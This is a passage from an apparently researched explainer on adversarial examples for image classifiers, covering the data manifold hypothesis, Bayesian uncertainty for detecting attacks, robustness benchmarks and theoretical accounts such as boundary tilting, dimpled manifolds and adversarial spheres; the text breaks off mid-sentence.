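# Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and whether uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data

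## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, while a person still sees the original class. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a horse as a truck after changes too small to notice, often with a stated probability close to 100 percent. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) revealed this effect in deep networks. More than ten years of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it.

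One explanation for adversarial examples is that the altered images lie off the data manifold, a thin surface inside the space of all possible images. Researchers assume that natural images lie on or near this surface. If the explanation is right, one possible remedy is to build classifiers whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, and to treat high uncertainty as a warning. The remedy could fail even if the explanation is right, and both depend on a distance that may be hard to measure.

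### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier takes an array of D numbers and returns a probability for each class. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, every image of that size is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, called the ambient space. p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c on input x. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

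The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the adversarial example and the original input. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write the standard definition as two conditions. For an input x whose correct class is y:

the most probable class at x + δ is not y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. What it permits depends on how one measures the size of δ, and two measures dominate the field:

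L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_D|

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. On 32 by 32 images, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can move each of the 3,072 values up or down by eight steps, about 3 percent of the range. Changing every value by the full eight steps gives a perturbation of L2 length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, while the usual L2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Two images of random noise are about 22.6 apart in L2 distance.

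To find δ, an attacker holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, the measure of error that training lowers by adjusting the weights. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small fixed step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, runs this attack during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed images correctly.

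Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within a budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so in practice it is measured under the strongest attack tried. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, every measured figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

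### How robust the best classifiers are

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, is the most heavily studied case. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, as it stood in April 2026, an ordinary network with no defence classifies 94.78 percent of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0 percent of them under attack at 8/255. The top entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained a large network adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong classifiers on a sample of 1,000 images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers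 Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report results under the L2 budget. The table sets the leaderboard's top entries at 8/255, for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), beside the best of those L2 results and the best of the four ImageNet classifiers:

| Images and budget | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
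| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

Wu and colleagues also claim robust accuracy of 74.97 percent on CIFAR-10 and 44.07 percent on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Both figures would beat the leaderboard's top entries, but they are self-reported and neither tops the leaderboard. They call for some caution because the leaderboard's second entry, a modified version of the top network, scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack but only 73.10 percent under a later attack better suited to its design.

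Making a model robust also reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained ones, matching architectures as closely as possible. The robust models' average loss in accuracy on these images ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks.

Robust accuracy may also have an upper limit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the performance of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 percent, regardless of computing power. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy under attack also levels off near 90 percent. In about one case in ten, the altered image no longer looked like its original class, so it was not an adversarial example by the definition at the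 start. The budget is only a proxy for whether a person still sees the original class, and 8/255 is sometimes too large for such small images.

### Early explanations

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do well on new test images and yet misclassify images very close to nearly every one of them. They suggested that adversarial examples form a set that has extremely low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one, but is dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and errs only on rational numbers. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier makes no errors on a random test, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily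 close to every test point. The example shows that perfect test accuracy is compatible with errors near every test point, but, as Tanay and Griffin objected, it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, w₁x₁ + … + w_Dx_D. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can push each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score then changes by

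ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|).

Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude m and the budget is 8/255. The score moves by about 96m. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by about 1.7m. No single pixel changes much, but thousands of small changes all pull the same way, and the more pixels there are, the worse it gets. Applied to a network, the same recipe replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss:

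x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. It works well, which did much to keep the linear explanation popular.

A later test went against the linearity explanation. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. If the explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial example should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the line from one to the other crosses more regions than a line in a random direction does. This rules out exact linearity, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that many small changes add up, because the number of regions does not measure how much the slope differs from one to the next.

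Tanay and Griffin themselves proposed that the boundary between two classes can be steeply tilted relative to the direction that separates the classes, so that it passes close to the data. Smith and Gal (2018) observe in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that many of these accounts are consistent with the further idea that training images occupy only a thin part of the space around them.

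### The data manifold

An image of a printed letter R on a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Sliding the letter horizontally or vertically, or rotating it, changes hundreds of pixel values at every step, but three numbers (two for position, one for angle) determine them all. The images produced this way form a curved three-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space. Varying the stroke thickness and slant adds two dimensions to the surface. It still fills almost none of the space, and a grid of randomly chosen greys will practically never show an R.

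According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images likewise lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the ambient space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate this at roughly 20 for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs, whose ambient space has 3,072 dimensions.

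The manifold is curved, so the midpoint between two points on it is generally off it. For example, averaging the R pixel by pixel with a copy shifted well to one side gives an image of two faint Rs, which sliding or rotating a single R cannot produce.

For any image x, the distance to the manifold M is the distance to the nearest point on it:

d(x, M) = the smallest value of ‖x − z‖₂ over all z in M.

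If a slight rotation of the letter changes the classifier's answer, the rotated image is an on-manifold adversarial example, at distance zero from the manifold. Adding a faint speckle that no position or angle of the letter could produce moves the image off the manifold. Most perturbations would move the image partly along the manifold and partly away from it.

If the original image lies on the manifold, its adversarial example can be no farther from the manifold than the length of the perturbation, because distance is measured to the nearest point on the manifold, which is no farther away than the original. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, that length is at most 1.74. Off-manifold adversarial examples are therefore never as far from the manifold as random noise is, and a method that relies on this distance must detect small departures.

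Distance to the manifold also differs from distance to the training data. The training set is a finite set of points on the manifold, so an unusual but natural photograph can lie on the manifold and still be far from every training image. Smith and Gal treat the two distances as interchangeable, as does much of the literature.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input. For example, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits a classifier learns from. An animal classifier should have high epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of a house number, because the photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data.

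If a network assigns half its probability to 1 and half to 7, the image could be ambiguous, or the training data could be insufficient to settle the answer. A single set of probabilities can't distinguish these cases. The Bayesian approach compares the predictions of many settings of the network's weights that fit the training data, each represented in proportion to its plausibility. This can't be computed exactly for large networks. A common approximation is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in one trained network and treats each random pattern as a different sampled model.

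Suppose T sampled models give the class probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, and call their average p̄. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c.

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, H(p̄), and it mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual models:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)].

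The remainder is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the models. It equals the information about the weights that one would expect to gain by learning the input's true label, which makes it a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, two models and logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
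|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Apparently clear | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The ambiguous input and the unfamiliar input have the same average probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, and therefore the same predictive entropy. Only their mutual information differs. Many detection studies use a simpler quantity, the variance of the probabilities across the sampled models. Smith and Gal show that this variance is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of mutual information.

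The last row matters most for adversarial examples. Both models are confident and agree with each other, so every uncertainty measure is low, and the measures would be just as low if both models were wrong.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the inputs on which its confidence is 90 percent, it should get 90 percent right:

P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q, for every q.

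The probability P refers to inputs drawn from some distribution, usually the one that supplied the test set, so calibration is an average over that distribution and guarantees nothing about any particular input. A classifier that states 90 percent confidence on each of 10,000 test images and gets 9,000 of them right is perfectly calibrated on that test set. Each of those images might still have an adversarial example close to it that the classifier gets wrong with 99 percent confidence. On those 10,000 adversarial examples, the classifier's average confidence would be 99 percent and its accuracy zero.

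### From distance to detection

Smith and Gal hypothesize that a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty should expose adversarial examples, and they test this on handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs. They reason that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, in regions where the training data do little to constrain the model, and that the classifier's uncertainty is, in theory, high far from the training data. If so, a system could flag any image whose uncertainty exceeds some threshold.

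Uncertainty serves as a proxy for distance from the data manifold, which is hard to measure directly. Distance between pixels is a poor guide to how similar two images look, and models of the probability of whole images are hard to scale up. Smith and Gal favour mutual information over predictive entropy because predictive entropy also rises when an input is ambiguous, so a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 would set off a false alarm.

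The argument has three links, and each can break while the others hold. The sections that follow test them in turn.

Some or all adversarial examples may lie on the data manifold, among ordinary natural images. Even a perfect measurement of distance from the manifold would not detect those that do.

A model is distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with distance from the training data, under a stated measure of distance. A trained network may not have this property. In a well-known example, ordinary networks confidently classify "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns far from any training image. The theoretical expectation that uncertainty rises away from the data also applies to exact Bayesian inference, which dropout only approximates.

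Detection may fail even with both of those in place. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial example above a random ordinary input, with 0.5 as chance. Unusual images that aren't adversarial can lower the AUC by scoring as high as the attacks. The attack itself can also lower it, as Smith and Gal recognised. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, and an attack that drives the probability of a wrong class towards 1 drives predictive entropy towards 0. In the two-class case, an adversarial example classified with 99 percent confidence can have at most 0.08 bits of mutual information, wherever it lies. Even an attacker who doesn't know about the detector will therefore tend to suppress its signal by making the classifier more confident.

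## Mathematical arguments for errors off the manifold

Training fits a classifier's output to the labels of the training images. If those images all lie on a thin surface, they don't constrain how steeply the output changes as an input leaves the surface. In the simplest cases, the slopes in directions off the surface keep the random values they had before training. Each slope may be small, but the effects of thousands of them on the output add up, as in the linear explanation.

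### A linear example

Suppose all the training data lie on the first axis of a 3,072-dimensional space, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with one class at +1 and the other at −1. A linear classifier predicts the class at +1 if its score, w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂, is positive. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the matching coordinate of the training inputs. Every coordinate after the first is zero, so w₂ to w₃₀₇₂ never change. In this example, training has brought w₁ to 2, and the other 3,071 weights are still at their starting value of 0.1.

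The input at +1 has a score of 2. An attacker who must stay on the axis has to move it by 1.0, to the midpoint between the classes, before the score reaches zero. An attacker who can move in any direction does best to go straight against the weights, and the distance to the boundary is then the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

2 / √(2² + 3,071 × 0.1²) = 2 / 5.89 ≈ 0.34.

This perturbation lowers the first coordinate by about 0.115 and each of the other 3,071 by less than 0.006, but those smaller changes together make up about 88 percent of its squared length. Most of the movement is in directions in which the training data never vary.

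What matters is the size of the trained weight relative to the combined length of the untrained ones:

| Case | Trained weight | Untrained weights | Distance to boundary | Squared length off the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 3,071 of size 0.1 | 0.34 | 88% |
| Fewer dimensions | 2 | 99 of size 0.1 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Smaller untrained weights | 2 | 3,071 of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 7% |
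| Longer training | 10 | 3,071 of size 0.1 | 0.87 | 23% |

A penalty on the weights produces the third case. The usual L2 penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size. The gradient from the data offsets this shrinkage for w₁ but not for the other weights, which decay towards zero. If ηλ is 0.001, they fall to a tenth of their size in about 2,300 steps. If the data keep w₁ at 2, an unconstrained attacker must then move the input almost as far as an attacker confined to the axis.

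Longer training also helps, but very slowly. Under the standard logistic loss, w₁ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching 10 takes more than 2,000 times as many steps as reaching 2.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin analysed linear classifiers in general by comparing them with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average image is closer. When a classifier's boundary passes about midway between the two class averages, the strength of its adversarial examples equals the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. In the linear example, the nearest-centroid weights lie along the first axis and the angle is about 70 degrees, out of a possible 90.

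Tanay and Griffin arrive at this measure by asking when a classifier has no adversarial examples. If reflecting every image of one class across the boundary produces genuine images of the other class, a person sees the change too, so the reflected images are not adversarial. They built such a case from images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so moving an image from the black class across the boundary turns its right half from black through grey to white.

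That case has 10,000 dimensions and a linear classifier, so linearity in high dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples, contrary to a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin also enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by about 50. The perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller than before, because the classifier's score grows with the number of pixels, as does the change that a perturbation makes to it.

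Their main result is that if the data have no variance along some direction z, rotating the boundary towards z changes no classifications, even as the angle approaches 90 degrees and the boundary comes arbitrarily close to the data. This is because the rotation multiplies every score by the same positive number. If the variance along z is small, few classifications change. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth along z, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2 percent of the classifications. Test accuracy therefore can't show whether the boundary is tilted.

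The result proves that some badly tilted boundaries lose almost no accuracy, but not that training finds one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. With a weak penalty, the classifier uses low-variance directions to fit the last few training images, and with a very strong penalty it approaches the nearest-centroid classifier. Untrained starting weights, as in the linear example, could also cause the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing it.

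### The number of off-manifold directions

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) drops the restriction to linear classifiers and examines codimension, the dimension of the ambient space minus the dimension of the manifold. A class of CIFAR-10 photographs with an intrinsic dimension of 20 has a codimension of 3,052.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give each class its own manifold and let the attacker start at any point on it and move a distance of up to ε. A robust classifier must be correct everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The manifold may be two-dimensional, but the tube has the full dimension of the ambient space. They argue that adversarial examples arise naturally when a classifier is correct on the manifold but wrong in much of the tube. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz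 and colleagues, 2018) instead relates adversarial examples to ordinary test errors on the manifold.

Adversarial training aims at correct answers within ε of each training point, that is, inside a ball around each one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the fraction of the tube that such balls can fill. For n training points on a two-dimensional manifold in d dimensions, their bound simplifies to

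2πε²n / (d × area of the manifold).

One of their test problems consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares, 2 apart. With 450 training points in a regular grid, balls of radius 1 centred on the points cover both squares. In 3,072 dimensions, the same balls fill at most about 0.12 percent of the tube of radius 1 around the squares. A ball reaches a point at height r above a square only if the ball's centre is within √(1 − r²) of the spot directly below the point. This distance is close to 0 for most of the tube, because in high dimensions nearly all of the tube's volume is at heights close to 1.

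A classifier could still be right outside the balls. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is right there if the training points are dense enough. For two parallel flat surfaces of dimension k, a distance of 2 apart, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare how far any spot on the surface may be from its nearest training point if the classifier is to be right throughout the tube:

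- nearest neighbour: 2√(1 − ε)
- balls of radius 1: √(1 − ε²)

Nearest neighbour works with gaps at least √2 times as wide in each of the k directions, so training on balls requires at least 2^(k/2) times as many points, or about a thousand times as many for k = 20. This comparison assumes the worst case for adversarial training, in which the network could give any output outside the balls.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained real networks on the two squares with a budget of 1. They still found adversarial examples within that budget, and the perturbations needed shrank as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points improved robustness, but nearest neighbour with 450 points was still more robust. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearest neighbour kept 78 percent accuracy on perturbed images that reduced an adversarially trained network's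 accuracy to zero. However, those perturbations targeted the network, and an attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled nearest neighbour too. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), replaced the balls with the regions closest to each training point and reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the perturbations, using two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 as the classes. They report how many perturbations came within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the share for directions drawn at random, which follows from geometry alone:

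| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

They take the high percentages as support for their account. At codimension 1, though, the only perpendicular direction runs straight towards or away from the other circle, and any sensible attack would follow it. At codimension 500, the perturbations are slightly less perpendicular than random directions. In a high-dimensional space, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface, so nearly perpendicular perturbations are weak evidence that a network is especially vulnerable off the manifold.

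### Two-layer networks on a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the linear example for a trained neural network. The network has one hidden layer of m units:

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m·x).

Here each w is a vector of d weights, and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Gradient descent trains these weights, which start at random values with variance 1/d, while each u stays fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. The training set may have any size and arrangement, but it must lie exactly in a flat subspace with ℓ directions perpendicular to it.

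As in the linear example, every training step changes w by a combination of training inputs. These have no component outside the subspace, so the perpendicular part of each w keeps its starting value. A unit is active at x if w·x is positive, and at a point in the subspace this depends only on the trained part of w. The slope of the output away from the subspace is therefore a sum over the active units of random vectors that training never touched. Such a sum is very unlikely to cancel. With k active units, its length is at least

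√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and nearly all directions are perpendicular to the subspace, this is about 0.5.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct one. For an input with a positive output, they add up the untrained parts of the units with negative u and subtract those of the units with positive u. Each untrained part has a squared length of about ℓ/d, while its overlap with all the others combined is only about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, a step in this direction raises the input to every unit with negative u and to no unit with positive u. A long enough step changes the sign of the output. The direction is the same for every input in the class, but the step length varies.

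The proof bounds that length by 8√2 × |N(x)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active units that push against the predicted class. For inputs with coordinates of about size 1, the input's length grows as √d, while the output at the training points nearest the boundary grows only as a power of log d. The perturbation therefore becomes tiny relative to the input as d increases.

The guarantee is weak for inputs the size of real images. With d = 3,072 and a quarter of the units counting towards k′, the bound is about 45 times the output, while the input has a length of about 55. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which at this size allows no more than eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof and report the same effect in experiments with deeper networks. The linear example also overstates the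 effect, because standard starting weights for 3,072 inputs are about 0.018, not 0.1. With those weights, the unconstrained attacker would have to move the input by 0.89 instead of 0.34.

The remedies from the linear case also work here. After T steps with an L2 penalty, the slope away from the subspace is at most (1 − ηλ)^T × √(2kℓ/md), with the same high probability as before. Smaller starting weights also lower the slope. Melamed and colleagues tested this second remedy on three-layer networks, using points on a sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, an attacker who could leave the subspace had to move a point farther to cause an error. The distance hardly changed for an attacker confined to the subspace, so this remedy does little for on-manifold errors.

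### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a conceptual model of how the whole decision boundary takes shape during training. Experiments support the model, but it is not a theorem.

We can picture all natural images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a three-dimensional box, with clusters of cats and clusters of guacamole scattered across it. According to Shamir and colleagues, a classifier separates the two classes with a boundary that lies almost flat along the sheet, passing just under the cats and just over the guacamole, or the reverse, because this is easier than putting vertical walls between the clusters.

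Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position and may pass well above or below a region of the sheet that contains both classes. The misclassified images there pull it towards the sheet, while the correctly classified ones exert little pull. Shamir and colleagues call this fast phase clinging. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends gently around the clusters until each is on the correct side. If the output changes steeply in the vertical direction, very shallow dimples are enough to give confident answers, so training tends to produce steep vertical slopes.

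An adversarial example is then a short step across the boundary. The network labels vast regions above and below the sheet as cat or guacamole, although nothing in them looks like either. The perturbation looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction that leads to real images of guacamole. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the boundary must bend more sharply between neighbouring clusters. This would explain why robust networks lose accuracy on unaltered images.

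Shamir and colleagues also reinterpret an experiment from *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. That paper attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images until a network mistook them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on those images alone. The new network classified many ordinary test images correctly, as one would expect if the perturbations contained predictive patterns. In the dimpled manifold model, the perturbed images form a slightly displaced sheet, and a boundary that fits their wrong labels lies close to the original boundary. Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations complementary.

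The two phases are visible when the data lie on a line in a plane or on a plane in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from the test images to a deep network's decision boundary dropped during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits a clinging phase, but the distance was already small before training, and a short distance doesn't show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

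They also tested whether perturbations leave the manifold of real images. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to each number in the code gave them a flat approximation to the manifold near each image. They then split each perturbation into a part along this flat surface and a part perpendicular to it, and ran separate attacks restricted to either part:

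| | MNIST | CIFAR-10, two classes | ImageNet, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions, out of total | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Perturbation length ÷ its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Length of on-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Length of unrestricted attack | about 1.0 | about 0.30 | about 0.15 |
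| Distance from image to its reconstruction | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.8 |

The on-manifold part of the perturbations accounted for only 2 to 8 percent of the change in the classifier's scores, and attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed to be only 1 to 3 percent longer than unrestricted ones. Most of each perturbation was therefore off the estimated manifold, but the same is true of a random direction. The perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST they were clearly less perpendicular than random directions, which Shamir and colleagues suggest may be because a linear classifier can sort the digits well.

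The on-manifold attacks provide less evidence than they seem to. If a classifier is nearly linear around an image, restricting the attack to a flat surface must lengthen the perturbation by about the ratio in the table's second row, and the measured figures are close to that. A random surface with the same number of dimensions would have lengthened it by a factor of about 5 to 7.

The pictures are better evidence that the autoencoder found meaningful directions. The on-manifold part of one perturbation darkened segments of an 8 so that it began to turn into a 2, and the on-manifold part of another made the ground under an aeroplane blue, like the sea around a ship. However, an average CIFAR-10 photograph was about 26 times as far from its reconstruction as from its adversarial example, and an average ImageNet photograph was about 260 times as far. The flat surface describes the manifold near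 the reconstruction, so it may have the wrong orientation at the photograph itself.

Little criticism of the model has been published, and there appears to be no published reply to it. Yannic Kilcher, who makes video reviews of machine-learning papers, discusses a rival "Stretchy Feature Model", according to the outline in Class Central's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

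### Curved manifolds, deep networks and real images

The proof by Melamed and colleagues doesn't extend easily to curved manifolds. It relies on directions in which no training input has any component, but a curved manifold can extend into every dimension of the space around it. When the letter R slides across its grid, it eventually passes over almost every pixel, and training changes the weights on all those pixels. There are still hundreds of off-manifold directions at any one position, but no weight is guaranteed to keep its starting value. Their 2023 paper lists curved manifolds as an open problem, along with deeper and convolutional networks.

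*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, the type most used for images, but with random weights. Its result may not hold after training, a limitation that Melamed and colleagues point out in earlier results for random networks.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a condition under which a deep network has no adversarial examples within a certain distance of an input. The network's output must vary little over the data, relative to the lowest probability density within that distance. Data on a thin surface have zero density in the surrounding space, so the result gives no guarantee in the case the manifold hypothesis describes.

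The theorems also don't show that real images meet their assumptions. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 dimensions contain the remaining 5 percent, but their theorem requires those dimensions to have no variance. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the off-manifold account can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and others found adversarial examples on the manifold too.

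The argument can still hold if the data vary slightly in the unused directions. Suppose the data in the linear example also have random noise, unrelated to the class, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the 3,071 unused directions. Training now shrinks the weights in those directions, but only by about 0.001 percent per step at a step size of 1, so reducing them to a tenth of their original size would take more than 200,000 steps. The attack would work almost as well as before.

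If the small variations do differ between the classes, they can help the model classify the training images. The slopes in those directions would then be learned rather than left over, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, and a penalty that removed the slopes would also remove information that helps classify ordinary images.

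## Mathematical arguments for errors on the manifold

Errors can also occur on the data manifold itself. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on data spread evenly over a known surface and found that almost every point on the surface was close to an error that was also on the surface. They attribute this closeness to the surface's geometry and the network's error rate, regardless of the network's design.

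### Two concentric spheres

The data are points in a 500-dimensional space. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred on the origin, so any boundary between the spheres classifies every point correctly. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so a point can leave the manifold only by moving inwards or outwards.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

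"Adversarial Spheres" searches for errors on the manifold with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original distance from the center after every step. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true class can't change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart, and the outer sphere, which is the other class, is 0.3 away.

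Two-dimensional slices through the space show why testing on random points missed the errors. In a random slice, the network's boundary was close to a circle midway between the classes. In a slice through two directions found by the attack, the network misclassified every point where the slice meets the outer sphere. Random test points almost never lie near such a slice.

The results depend heavily on the number of dimensions. The attack found no errors when the same procedure used fewer than 100 dimensions, although some may have existed. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

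Distance from the manifold can't be used to detect these errors, and neither can distance from the training data. Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly all about equally far apart, and a point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 from its nearest training point, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

### The isoperimetric argument

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the inner sphere, and we can arrange the errors to be as far as possible from the rest of the sphere. The best arrangement is a single round cap. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality: of all regions with a given area, a cap gains the least area when we add every point within a fixed distance of it.

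On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 percent of the area is a small patch around a pole, far from most of the surface. In 500 dimensions, such a cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size, and its distribution is close to normal. The cap consists of the 1 percent of points with the largest first coordinate, which means a first coordinate above about 2.33/√500, or 0.104. Most other points have a first coordinate near zero, so they are about 0.10 from the cap.

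For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere of an n-dimensional space, the same reasoning gives

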